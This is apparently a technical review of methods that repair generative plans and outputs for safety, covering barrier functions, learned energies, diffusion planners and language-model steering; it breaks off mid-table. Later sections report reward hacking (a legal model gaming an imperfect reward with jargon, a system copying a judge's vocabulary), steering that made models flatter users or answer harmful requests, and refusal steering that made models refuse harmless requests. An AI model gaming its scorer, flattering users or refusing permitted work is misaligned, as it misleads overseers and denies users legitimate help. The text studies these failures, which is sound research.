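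Every accepted command leaves the vehicle with a tested way to stop, which it can use if the next command fails the test. This keeps the vehicle safe indefinitely, provided that the equations are right, the obstacles do not move, and nothing goes wrong between the simulated moments, which are a quarter of a second apart.

The planner shields all 20,000 candidates at each denoising step and then averages them, giving more weight to the better ones. An average of safe plans can be unsafe, since one may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, so the planner shields the final plan again.

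The shielded planner never violated a constraint in 100 parking attempts per vehicle among 36 obstacles. It succeeded every time with a car and with a simple truck and trailer, and 98% of the time when the truck also had limited acceleration. Planning took 0.3 to 1.6 seconds. Gradient guidance violated a constraint in 43% of attempts with the simple truck and 20% with the acceleration-limited truck, although its energy function used a simplified collision measure because the exact one was too slow to compute.

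Stopping is a good backup in a car park, but it can be dangerous in moving traffic, as Ku and Lyu point out, and a robot in mid-hop cannot stop.

### Combining guidance with predictive control

Model predictive control can enforce constraints over a whole plan by solving an optimization problem that includes the equations of motion. The problem is generally not convex, so a solver that starts from a poor initial plan may run out of time before it finds a safe one. In D-SafeMPC, Sayar and colleagues use guidance to supply the initial plan. As in CoBL-Diffusion, one gradient steers the plan away from obstacles and another towards the goal. In the last 10 of 20 denoising steps, a predictive controller then replaces the plan with a nearby one that satisfies the constraints.

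They compared this with DPCC, an earlier method that uses a similar projection without the guidance. Among moving obstacles, a simulated robot arm using D-SafeMPC reached its goal without violating any constraints in 87.5% to 100% of runs across three scenes. The best version of DPCC in each scene succeeded in 60% to 80%. Among fixed obstacles, D-SafeMPC succeeded in 80% of runs and the best version of DPCC in 90%. With only 20 runs per planner and scene, that last gap is two runs.

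The planner assumes that every obstacle's position is known throughout the plan. Its failures show that a hard constraint is enforced only if the solver finds a solution in time, and the published algorithm has no fallback for when it does not. Sayar and colleagues ran the planner on a physical arm among fixed obstacles, with the arm's movement limits scaled down to 5% to keep it precise.

### Generating one movement at a time

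The mismatch between denoising and movement disappears if each step of generation is also a step of movement. Jang and colleagues used this idea to build a planner called SafeStreamingFlow. A network predicts only the robot's next position and velocity, a simple controller calculates a command to get there, and a filter makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies the barrier condition. After the robot moves, the network predicts the next state from where the robot now is.

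The command usually sets an acceleration, which affects the position only two steps later, so the filter needs a *high-order* barrier condition. This condition limits how fast b may fall and how fast the margin to that limit may shrink. For a round obstacle, this gives a small optimization problem with quadratic constraints.

The filter solves one such problem per movement, whereas SafeDiffuser corrects every waypoint at every denoising step. In the largest maze, the filter solves 384 problems and SafeDiffuser solves about 98,000. The time saving is smaller, at 3.5 seconds per path instead of 10.1, because a computer can solve SafeDiffuser's problems in batches. The difference in time was much larger for the hopping robot, which needs a new command every few milliseconds. The filter took 7.3 milliseconds per command, and SafeDiffuser took 1,012.

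The hopping robot stayed below the ceiling in all 100 runs, and its score fell only from 57.4 without the filter to 51.4 with it. SafeDiffuser scored 16.6. This is the fairest comparison because all methods could replan during the run, while in the other tasks the earlier methods had to plan once and then follow the plan.

SafeStreamingFlow also had trouble on one race track, where it planned the whole drive in advance and could not react along the way. 20% of the drives entered the forbidden region. The plans passed 6 to 12 centimetres outside it, but the car strayed from its plan by about 17 centimetres. Planning with a wider margin might have prevented this. Jang and colleagues do not prove that the filter always has a solution. In the largest maze, the solver failed on about 0.1% of steps, and a few runs broke the constraint.

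The four newer methods made different assumptions and faced different tests, so their results do not rank them:

| Method | What it assumes | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded diffusion (Kim and colleagues) | Exact equations of motion, fixed obstacles and a safe backup | No violations in 300 simulated parking attempts |
| PC-Diffuser (Ku and Lyu) | A simple car model and predicted paths of other vehicles | Collisions in 10.3% of 68 difficult scenes |
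| D-SafeMPC (Sayar and colleagues) | Equations of motion and future positions of all obstacles | Goal reached within all constraints in 80% to 100% of runs |
| SafeStreamingFlow (Jang and colleagues) | Equations of motion and a filter that finds a solution | No violations with the hopper, 1% of runs in the warehouse, up to 20% on a race track |

### What happens if the barrier is learned

The barrier functions in these tests were all formulas an engineer could write down, such as the distance to a circle, the height of a ceiling or the gap between two cars. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint may be unknown in practice, and suggest learning it from recorded trajectories. Learned safety energies are usually used when the constraint is unknown.

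Liu and colleagues plan with simulators that provide no gradients, so they turn the discrete barrier condition back into a penalty on violations and search by trial. They prove that the plan they compute satisfies the condition if the ideal plan satisfies it with some margin and the planner's errors are small enough. The permitted error shrinks with the square of the margin, so half the margin allows only a quarter of the error. The proof covers errors from approximating the diffusion model and from stopping the search early, but it assumes that b and the simulator are exact.

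When the barrier function b is learned, the filter keeps the robot inside the learned safe set. A waypoint can satisfy the barrier condition and still be inside an obstacle whose radius the network underestimated, unless a margin covers the network's error.

Ravula and Ramesh's arm planner corrects each step with nearly the same formula as the worked example, but its barrier is a neural network, and 18% of its plans collided with a fixed cylinder. The limit on step size or the curvature of the learned function may have caused some of those collisions, and solving a quadratic program at every step might have prevented some of them. But no solver could have prevented a collision in a configuration that the network scored as safe, because the constraint was already satisfied there.

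## Why a repaired output can still be unsafe

A repair loop can stop before it reaches low energy. It can also reach low energy at a candidate that violates the true constraint, or produce safe waypoints with an unsafe motion between them. A developer can detect only the first of these failures from the learned energy. The energy looks normal in the other two, so the developer needs another way to detect them.

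### When the search stops at high energy

Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, documented how potential fields fail on a real robot, which weighed 125 kilograms and drove at up to 0.8 metres per second. A U-shaped obstacle can trap such a robot because the target pulls it into the dead end while the walls push it back. At a doorway, the combined repulsion from the two posts points straight away from the opening, so the robot may turn back even though it would fit through. In a narrow corridor where one wall jutted out, the robot swung from side to side and eventually collided. Their analysis shows that oscillation becomes more likely when the robot drives faster, steers more sluggishly or updates its commands less often.

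Learned energies can have the same traps. Suppose three round obstacles of radius 1 overlap, and a waypoint lies 0.9 from each of their centres, which are spaced at equal angles around it. If each obstacle contributes max(0, 1 − distance)², the total energy is 0.03. The gradients of the three terms cancel at the waypoint, so the total gradient is zero. The waypoint could leave between any two of the obstacles by moving 1.08, but the energy along that path rises to 0.097 before it falls to zero. Gradient descent with small steps never increases the energy, so the waypoint stays inside all three obstacles.

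Sometimes no safe output exists. Suppose one rule requires a robot to stay at least 1 metre from a wall and another requires it to stay within 0.8 metres of the same wall. With squared penalties of equal weight, gradient descent settles at 0.9 metres, where the robot breaks both rules. Similarly, a car going too fast to stop in time has no safe command available.

Dai and Du note that a sum of constraint energies is harder to minimize than any one of its terms. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing penalty weights for early neural networks that searched for short tours through several cities. When the penalties were weak, the network could settle on an impossible tour, such as one that visits two cities at once, but strong penalties made the energy hard to search.

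One remedy is *Langevin dynamics*, which adds random noise ε to each repair step:

x ← x − η∇E(x) + √(2ηT)·ε

The temperature T sets the strength of the noise. The waypoint has to climb 0.067 in energy to leave the trap between the three obstacles. The average time it takes to escape is roughly proportional to e^(0.067/T), which is about 4 at T = 0.05 but more than 800 at T = 0.01. Strong noise gets the waypoint out sooner, but it can also push a safe waypoint back in. A system can therefore start with a high temperature, lower it gradually and finish with ordinary repair steps.

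Restarts help when different starting points lead to different outputs. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) analyse a generative model whose outputs fall into two distant groups of equal size. In terms of safety, one group has energy 0 and the other has a high energy, with no slope inside either group. They prove that common forms of guidance end in the low-energy group only half the time, however large the difference in energy. Running the model n times and keeping the output with the lowest energy succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−n), which is about 97% for five runs. But if only 1% of starts led to a safe output, five runs would succeed about 5% of the time.

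Dai and Du describe a more elaborate method, *parallel energy minimization*, which refines many candidates at once. At each stage it copies low-energy candidates more often than high-energy ones, adds noise to all of them and takes a gradient step. This spends less computation on starting points that don't lead to low energy.

A system can detect a failed search by computing the energy after the last step. To find the cause, a developer can record the gradient of each constraint separately. Large gradients that nearly cancel out indicate conflicting constraints, whereas small ones indicate that the energy is nearly flat at that point. If varied restarts all end at high energy, there may be no safe candidate within reach, and the system needs to use its fallback. However, trying more restarts makes it more likely that the lowest energy found is low because of an error in the learned energy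 function.

### Why descent finds the energy's mistakes

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. To create one, an attacker computes the gradient of the network's score with respect to the input and uses it to change the input. A repair loop does the same calculation to make a candidate safer, but the gradient only shows how to lower the score.

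Small errors in the learned energy can add up to a large one along the gradient. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. Suppose the learned energy contains an error with a slope of 0.01 for each value, upwards for some values and downwards for others. Changing every value by 0.001 at random typically changes the energy by about 0.004. If every change instead lowers the energy, the total fall is 1.5, almost 400 times as much, although the image looks the same. Gradient descent moves in this direction, so it amplifies an error that tests with random changes would almost never reveal.

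*RetraQ* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) shows that an energy can be exactly right on all realistic actions and still have a misleading gradient. The paper's score is high for good actions, so its sign is reversed here. Suppose all realistic actions lie on a line, where u is the position along the line and v is the signed distance from it. The energies −u − 0.75v and −u + 0.75v are equal wherever v is zero, so no test on realistic actions can distinguish them. But repair steps using the two energies move an action to opposite sides of the line.

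On a 16-dimensional problem with a known true objective, plain gradient descent reached a predicted energy of −1.50, but the true energy was 16.8. The proposed method uses a pretrained action generator to filter the gradient, weakening the part that leads away from realistic actions, and then to move the corrected action back towards them. In both versions that moved the action back, the predicted and true energies differed by at most 0.07. The filter worked less well in high dimensions, and at 512 dimensions it left at least 84% of the unwanted part of the gradient in place.

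Liu and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot that had to insert a charging plug. The original control network succeeded in 55% of trials. When they trained it on actions that an earlier gradient method had corrected by a large amount, it never succeeded, and the robot repeatedly hit the table. Trained on actions from their own method, it succeeded in 60%. The score measured expected task success rather than safety, but following its gradient without the right corrections still made the robot behave dangerously.

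An energy can also be unreliable on the actions that repair starts from. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a common training method that collects most of its examples from a cautious fallback policy. If that policy never grasps a bag, the training data contain almost no examples of a robot dragging one along a table. In use, the robot's main control network outputs such actions, and the energy has to score them.

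### How the gap grows with optimization

Researchers have measured a similar effect, called *over-optimization*, in language models. As a system optimizes a learned reward, that reward keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs levels off or falls. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Gao and colleagues established this pattern in 2023. True reward at first grew like the square root of the model's divergence from its original behaviour, then declined beyond some point.

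Aouad and colleagues studied how much optimization a given amount of training data can support. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judgement and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used the smaller models to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest true reward they could reach grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The same formula may not hold for repair, because they selected among finished responses instead of following gradients.

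*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case in which quality fell almost from the start. The paper trained a language model on legal reasoning with an imperfect reward and measured its accuracy on 84 separate questions:

| Training step | Reward used in training | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points during training. The answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, so they looked more professional even though they were wrong more often. This training changed the model's weights and repair changes one output at a time, but both can exploit a faulty score.

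Not every error leads to such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a score with a constant error still ranks all outputs correctly, so choosing the best-scoring one does no harm. But a constant error does matter in a repair loop that stops at a fixed threshold. If the energy is always 0.2 too low, the loop can stop while the true energy is still up to 0.2 above the threshold.

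Wahi also argues that outputs kept close to the original can still exploit a faulty score, because the score may already be wrong nearby. In one of his examples, a small change to a system's instructions made it copy the vocabulary that an automatic judge favored. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

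*MIRA* (2025) considers image-generation methods that follow a reward's gradient to adjust the random noise from which an image starts. A tiny change to the noise can produce a very different image, so limiting how much the noise changes does not keep the image close to the original. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) shows that one such method added more and more unnatural fine patterns as it ran, because the patterns raised the score.

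Guidance can concentrate outputs too tightly at low energy even when the energy is exact. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove this for a bell-shaped distribution of outputs and an energy equal to the squared distance from a target. At a guidance scale where exact sampling would keep 20% of the original variance, a common approximation keeps only 1.8%. With a learned energy, concentrating outputs this tightly where the energy is lowest would make exploitation more likely.

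More training data may not solve the problem. When Agrawal and colleagues retrained their world model on plans produced by gradient descent, the gap between the model's predictions and the simulator's results did not shrink. It shrank only when they trained the model on deliberately altered inputs.

To detect when repair exploits errors in the energy function, a developer needs a measurement that the repair loop does not optimize, such as a simulator result, a human review or a score from a model trained on different data. Plotting this measurement against the number of repair steps shows whether it improves along with the energy. A second scorer trained on the same data provides weaker evidence because it may have learned the same mistakes.

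### Johansson's logic experiment

In *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories*, Johansson (2026) reports a case in which the energy fell but the answers got worse. The task was to solve small logic puzzles with five true-or-false variables and three to ten clauses such as "A or not B or C". A correct answer satisfies every clause.

An encoder network turns the puzzle into a vector h of 64 numbers. A planner then applies gradient descent to a sequence of eight vectors, and a decoder network turns the last one into an answer. The learned energy depends on how well each vector fits the puzzle, how well neighbouring vectors fit together and how smooth the sequence is. Johansson trained the energy function with a hinge loss to give reference sequences lower energy than distorted or planned ones.

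Direct decoding of h satisfied about 95% of the clauses. Decoding with the planner satisfied about 56%, although the energy fell steadily as the planner ran.

Johansson's main explanation is that the decoder was trained only on vectors from the encoder, while the planner produced vectors far from any of these. The energy also barely correlated with the share of satisfied clauses. It was trained by comparing sequences with one another, without using the decoded answers. Sequences for different puzzles ended up in the same low-energy region, which did not correspond to correct answers. Johansson suggests that the planning steps may also have been too large for the decoder, and the distorted training examples too crude for the energy to learn fine distinctions.

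The paper is inconsistent about when the damage happened. In one passage, satisfaction falls as planning continues, while in another it stays constant for 200 steps as the energy decreases. The starting point could explain a constant value, because the planner sets only the first vector to h and fills the other seven with small random numbers. The decoder would then have received an unfamiliar vector even before the first step. In that case, descent failed to improve the answers but did not cause the damage.

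The 56% figure is also odd because it would be worse than random guessing, which satisfies 87.5% of clauses that contain three different variables. Perhaps it is the share of puzzles with every clause satisfied, although Johansson defines it as the share of clauses satisfied.

Johansson proposes two fixes. The first trains the decoder on both the encoder's and the planner's vectors, weighted equally. The second adds a penalty λ‖z − h‖² to the planner's objective to keep each vector z in the sequence close to h. The paper describes six sets of ablations, including tests of both fixes and of a planner that starts all eight vectors near h, but leaves the full results to a later version, so it does not show whether either fix works.

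This was a small synthetic reasoning test that did not involve safety. Its five variables allow only 32 answers, so a computer could try them all. The other two tasks offer no evidence that descent helps. On the shortest-path task, the energy fell but accuracy was 0% to 3% with or without planning, and on the arithmetic task the energy was flat. The proposed mechanism could still matter for repairing a language model's hidden state, because the later layers may then receive activations unlike any from training.

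A developer could detect this failure by decoding the answer every few steps and checking it against the clauses. If no such check is available, the distance from h can serve as a warning, though it shows only that the vector has become unfamiliar.

### Violations between checked points

Even an exact energy can miss a collision if the system scores only waypoints. As in the earlier example, two safe waypoints can lie on opposite sides of a disc. If the disc has radius 1 and is centered at the origin, waypoints at (−1.1, 0) and (1.1, 0) are each 0.1 outside it, but 2 of the 2.2 units of straight path between them lie inside.

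Denser checks solve this if there is a limit, L, on how much the energy can change per unit of distance. If neighbouring points are s apart, the energy between them is then at most Ls/2 higher than at the nearer point. For the energy 1 − |x|, L is 1, so a margin of 0.1 is enough if the points are at most 0.2 apart. This requires ten extra points on this path. With only the original two, the margin would have to be 1.1. Denser checks make planning slower, however, and according to *FACTO* (2026), a planner for robot arms, this is the basic difficulty with optimizing waypoints.

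For obstacles with straight sides, planners can require every two consecutive positions to lie beyond the same side. The straight path between them then stays beyond that side too. *Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning* (2025) shows that this rule also forbids some safe shortcuts around corners, which can make the vehicle take an extra time step.

*Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) measured the effect of these gaps on planners that had to keep collision risk below a limit. Some planners enforced the limit only at the planning steps. When the researchers checked the risk between steps, these planners did worse as the environment became more complex, and in the most constrained environment none of their plans met the limit. Versions that enforced the limit in continuous time remained reliable throughout.

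A program may enforce safety constraints only at sampled moments, even when the proof behind it covers continuous time. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), which deals with robots among hidden moving obstacles, acknowledges that its method has this gap, so violations between samples remain possible. Checking the finished motion at much shorter intervals than the planner used can expose such violations.

### Planned and executed motion

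A safe plan can still lead to unsafe behavior if the robot doesn't follow it closely. For example, in tests by Jang and colleagues, a race car strayed far enough from its plan to enter a forbidden region that the plan had avoided. A similar problem occurs in language models when rounding turns a repaired embedding into a different token, because the output is then not the candidate that the energy function scored.

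A repaired output can still be unsafe if the repair relies on an inaccurate model of how the robot moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares two learned safety scores. One evaluates states predicted by a fixed model of the robot's motion, and the other evaluates the current state and proposed action directly. The score that used actions directly worked better when the robot's real dynamics differed from the fixed model, but the score based on predicted states worked better when large random errors frequently disturbed the actions.

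*When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that a learned world model can be too optimistic and predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions, which delays a correction until it may be too late. The model's own uncertainty estimate may not reveal the error, so the paper's method compares each prediction with what happened and uses the recent errors to set a range of possible next states. It then scores the action by the worst state in that range. This can detect a model that has become unreliable, but only after some of its predictions have been wrong while the robot was operating.

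### Hazards missing from the data

An energy function cannot reflect a danger that its inputs do not show. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* tested this with a robot that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. A safety filter trained with an ordinary camera and an infrared camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. A filter trained with the ordinary camera alone failed in 85% of trials, because the images reveal little about temperature.

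In another test, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. With only a camera, the world model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor as well, it made this mistake only once. A full bottle looks the same as an empty one until rice comes out. An energy computed from the image therefore has the same value and gradient in both cases, so repair cannot help.

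The paper proposes a test for each problem. To check whether a sensor reveals the current danger, it estimates how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. For the wax, the ordinary camera removed 22% and the infrared camera removed 80%. Accuracy would have hidden much of this difference, since a classifier using only the ordinary camera was right 87% of the time. For the rice, the camera removed 96%, because a spill is easy to see once it has happened. The researchers therefore tested whether the danger is predictable by running the world model 16 steps ahead on recorded attempts and comparing its predictions with the real outcomes.

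A learned representation can also lose information that the sensors provided. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that an encoder can predict its own next vector well while discarding every unstable part of the system's motion. A proof about these vectors then does not automatically apply to the real system.

Training data can also leave out a whole type of failure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model for a simulated car without any examples of the car entering a rectangular danger zone. When they had the model predict a drive into the zone, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe place outside it. An energy computed from these predictions would classify the drive as safe.

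Seo and colleagues detect unfamiliar situations by training several networks to predict the next state. If the predictions differ by more than a threshold, the filter treats the situation as a failure and steers away from it. They choose the threshold so that it rarely flags familiar situations, but the filter can still miss unfamiliar dangers because the networks may all make the same wrong prediction.

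Disagreement between scorers is even less useful for a hazard that nobody labelled in otherwise familiar data. If developers train several scorers to recognise nudity, all of them may give a violent image a low energy. A simulator can also miss hazards, as when Ahmed and Begum's digital replica predicted success for grasps that failed in reality. Developers can find such hazards only through evidence from outside the training process, such as accident reports, findings from reviewers who look for other kinds of harm, or readings from a sensor that the energy function does not use.

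## Why a repaired output can become unusable

A repaired output can score as safe and still be unusable, such as a path no robot could drive, a sentence that repeats itself, or an image with nothing recognizable in it. Such outputs have usually left the data manifold, the thin region where realistic outputs lie. An output can also stay realistic but become useless, such as a plan that avoids every collision by keeping the robot still.

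### What a safety gradient leaves out

Suppose a robot starts at 0 metres and there is an obstacle at 2 metres. Its plan lists its positions at one-second intervals as 0, 1 and 2 metres, and its speed as 1 metre per second throughout. The safety energy scores only the positions, so a repair step changes the last position to 1.5 metres and leaves the speeds alone, because changing them would not lower the energy. The plan now has low energy, but its positions no longer match its speeds, and a robot that follows the listed speeds still hits the obstacle.

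An engineer could fix this plan by requiring positions and speeds to agree, but nobody can write a similar rule for everything that makes a sentence coherent or a face recognizable.

A candidate with more values can be spoiled in more ways. In *Denoising as Projection*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plan 64 steps at a time for a small simulated vehicle. Each step has four numbers for position and heading and two for the controls, for a total of 384. The starting state and the 128 control values determine all the others. If a gradient pointed in a random direction in this space, about two thirds of its squared length would be in directions that lead away from plans the vehicle could follow. The share is probably much larger for images, since hardly any combination of pixel values looks like a photograph.

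### LoMAP and paths through walls

Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, blame inexact guidance for many of the impossible plans that diffusion planners produce. They study planners like Diffuser, whose reward network scores an unfinished plan by the mean of the reward J over the plans it could become, not by the exact log(mean of e^J). By Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a curved function with the function of an average,

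mean of J ≤ log(mean of e^J)

The network therefore underrates any unfinished plan that could still turn out well or badly. This alone need not distort guidance, because an error that was the same everywhere would leave the gradient unchanged. Lee and Choi therefore compare the gradients themselves. They state that, if the reward is not constant, there is some noisy plan for which

‖∇J_exact − ∇J_learned‖ ≥ c√d/σ

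where d is the number of values in the plan, σ is the noise level and c is a positive constant that does not depend on d. By this bound, a plan with four times as many values can have twice the error.

Lee and Choi's proof is incomplete. They write the difference between the gradients as a weighted average of noise vectors, each about √d long. Vectors that point in different directions largely cancel in an average, but they assert that for some noisy plan the vectors stay aligned, and they don't construct such a plan. The bound also doesn't show how common such plans are.

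The argument carries over to safety because it never uses the fact that J measures reward, so J can equally be −wE.

Lee and Choi's remedy, LoMAP, returns the plan to the neighbourhood of recorded plans after every guided step. Like the projector in Planning as Descent, it corrects what the gradient spoils, but it needs no training:

1. The diffusion model takes a denoising step with guidance.
2. LoMAP computes the clean estimate of the plan and finds the most similar plans in the training data.
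3. It adds noise to these neighbours to match the current noise level.
4. It finds the few directions that account for 99% of the variation among the noisy neighbours.
5. It removes every part of the current plan that does not lie along these directions.

If the only remaining direction were (0.6, 0.8), for example, step 5 would move a plan at (1, 2) to (1.32, 1.76).

Lee and Choi tested this in a large simulated maze. They drew random pairs of start and goal, sampled several paths for each pair, and counted a pair as a failure if at least one path went through a wall. (A figure caption describes the measure as the share of paths, but the text counts pairs.)

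| Paths sampled per pair | Diffuser | Guidance away from walls | Diffuser with LoMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 49% | 35% |
| 20 | 62% | 54% | 35% |
| 30 | 66% | 61% | 38% |

The method in the middle column is the closest to safety repair. It represents the walls as rows of spheres and follows a gradient away from them, but it did little better than Diffuser alone. Lee and Choi suspect that gradients work poorly in such an irregular free space.

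LoMAP still failed for more than a third of the pairs. If every path had the same independent chance of crossing a wall, a failure rate of 35% with ten paths would grow to 73% with thirty. The rate grew only to 38%, so the failures seem to cluster in difficult pairs. One possible cause is that LoMAP's directions also allow blends of its neighbours, which can cross a wall even if none of the neighbours does.

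Diffuser received only a start and a goal in this test, so it may have crossed walls without any reward gradient pushing it. Simulated walking and running tasks provide better evidence about guidance. Lee and Choi compared each planned next state in these tasks with the state the simulator would have produced. LoMAP reduced the squared error between the two on all nine datasets, by 8% to 39%. In mazes with a four-legged robot, adding LoMAP to a planner that first chooses intermediate goals raised the average score from 55.3 to 86.7.

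### Denoising after each gradient step

Zhang and colleagues need neither neighbours nor a search through the training data. Ordinary guidance adds the gradient after the model has denoised the sample, so nothing corrects the gradient's effect within that step. Their method, Denoising-Corrected Gradient Guidance, takes the gradient step first:

z = x_t − η∇f(x_t)

x_(t−1) = (1 − ε)x_t + ε·D(z)

f is the objective to reduce, D is the pretrained denoiser, which returns the clean estimate, and ε is the fraction by which the noise level falls in one step. Each step needs one gradient and one call to D, without backpropagating through D.

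Suppose realistic candidates lie on the horizontal axis, the denoiser returns the nearest point on that axis, and ε is 0.5. The sample is at (1, 0), and the gradient step would move it by (0.3, 0.4). Ordinary guidance moves it to (1.3, 0.4), which is off the axis. The corrected method denoises (1.3, 0.4) to (1.3, 0) and averages that with the current sample to get (1.15, 0), so the sample progresses more slowly but stays realistic.

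A real denoiser is only approximately a projection. Zhang and colleagues analyse the difference for three kinds of data: Gaussian data on a flat subspace, data that fill a bounded convex set, and data on a bounded smooth surface. For convex sets, the difference is at most a constant times the noise level σ. For smooth surfaces, it is at most a constant times σ|log σ| if σ is small and the sample is already near the surface. They then prove that, for flat subspaces and convex sets, the method approaches the best realistic candidate if f is strongly convex (bowl-shaped). In these two cases, each step also cuts the distance from the realistic set by at least the fraction ε. With ε = 0.1, 50 steps leave at most about 0.5% of that distance.

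Neural safety energies are rarely convex. For smooth nonconvex costs, the proofs show only that some step comes close to a point where the cost f is flat along the realistic set, and such a point can still be unsafe. The theory also assumes an exact denoiser and training data that match the set of acceptable candidates.

In the vehicle test, f was the squared distance from a reference path. Zhang and colleagues generated 100 plans for each path and measured the cost twice, first for the positions in the plan and then for the positions the vehicle reached when it carried out the plan's controls:

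| Reference path | No guidance | Ordinary guidance | Corrected guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.38 planned, 1.49 executed | 0.020 planned, 1.17 executed | 0.060 planned, 0.22 executed |
| First random path | 0.51 planned, 0.57 executed | 0.005 planned, 0.36 executed | 0.017 planned, 0.07 executed |
| Second random path | 6.54 planned, 6.36 executed | 0.052 planned, 3.88 executed | 0.021 planned, 0.18 executed |

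With ordinary guidance, the executed cost was 59 to 79 times the planned cost. The gradient had moved the positions towards the reference without adjusting the controls to match, as in the example of the robot and the obstacle. With corrected guidance, the executed cost was about 4 to 9 times the planned cost. An earlier method that also calculates the denoiser's derivatives did slightly better on the circle and worse on the other two paths.

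On standard walking and running tasks, the gains over ordinary guidance were small; the largest was from 93.0 to 94.8. None of these tests used a safety energy. But if a safety energy scored only the planned positions, ordinary guidance could lower it in the same way while the vehicle still drove away from those positions.

### Broken text and side effects in language models

Steering a language model by pushing hard on its hidden states can make it repeat itself. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered models towards 60 concepts and had a larger model grade the results. Where steering succeeded, fluency usually fell. One small model steered towards carrots wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Models trained to follow instructions remained fluent, but mainly because the steering hardly affected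 them.

Researchers often check fluency with *perplexity*, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Across Macocco and colleagues' experiments, perplexity had no correlation with graded fluency, because repetitive text is easy to predict. The share of distinct words in a text had a correlation of 0.81 with graded fluency.

Perplexity is more informative when the text is fixed and the steered model predicts it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles while steering a model away from fabrication. As the steering strength rose from 0.5 to 1.5, perplexity rose from 5.2 to 13.9 with a direction computed from prompts, and from 8 to 276 with one computed from responses. Steering in random directions left perplexity almost unchanged, so the damage depended on direction as well as strength. Moderate steering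 can be nearly harmless. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), average fluency fell only from 4.16 to 3.98 on a five-point scale.

Fluent text can also change in ways nobody intended. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to stop refusing, make fewer false claims or show less bias, then measured their behaviour on 18 datasets. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Social behaviour deteriorated most, by up to 76%, with models flattering users more or trying to prolong conversations. Steering against false claims shifted one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. It also made Llama-3.1-8B more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests, even when the system steered only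 on prompts that seemed to need it.

By default, Siu and colleagues reject any steering setting that changes next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this limit, steering against refusals and false claims was more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled. All five methods use fixed directions, so the size of the side effects may differ for a learned energy. The energy's gradient still contains no term for flattery or political balance unless a developer adds one.

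### Standing still and refusing everything

The easiest way to make an output safe is often to make it do nothing. A stationary robot rarely hits a fixed obstacle, a blank image contains no nudity, and a model that refuses every request never helps with a harmful one. If the energy measures only danger, these *trivial repairs* score at least as well as a useful output.

Siu and colleagues did not test steering towards refusal, because earlier work had shown that it makes models refuse everything. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 steering directions from different types of refusal, such as refusing to help with crimes or saying that a question is incomplete. At the reported strength, every direction made Gemma-2-9B refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of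 direction mainly affected how the refusals were worded.

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), the same model refused 8 of 50 harmless questions when steered with one set of internal features and 7 when steered with another. Steering with random features at equal strength caused no refusals in 150 trials. When asked how to learn Spanish, the steered model called it "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

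A trivial repair, such as a refusal, does not always stay safe as the push gets stronger. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on unsafe requests peaked at 90% to 95% under moderate pushes, then fell almost to zero under stronger ones. The strongest pushes probably disrupted the model too much for it to refuse coherently.

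An energy function that accounts for the task can avoid trivial repairs. Jiang and colleagues labelled refusals of harmless requests as bad, and their steering increased helpful answers. The equivalent for a robot is a penalty for failing to reach the goal, which brings back the problem of weighing safety against the task.

### Loss of variety

Repair can also make different outputs alike. Suppose the energy is (x − 2)² and the step size is 0.25. Each step halves the distance between any two candidates, so two that start 1 apart are about 0.001 apart after ten steps. Stopping each repair at a safety threshold would preserve more of the difference.

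Lee and Choi observed a loss of variety in an earlier method that guides plans away from infeasible ones. It removed many paths through walls, but the remaining paths crowded into a few routes, while those from LoMAP stayed more varied. They show this only in pictures of sampled paths. In Macocco and colleagues' tests, the more successfully a method introduced a concept, the more similar its texts became. Some similarity is unavoidable when every text must be about the same concept, such as carrots, but some came from models repeating the same word.

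### Comparing the remedies

The main remedies preserve different things:

| Remedy | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
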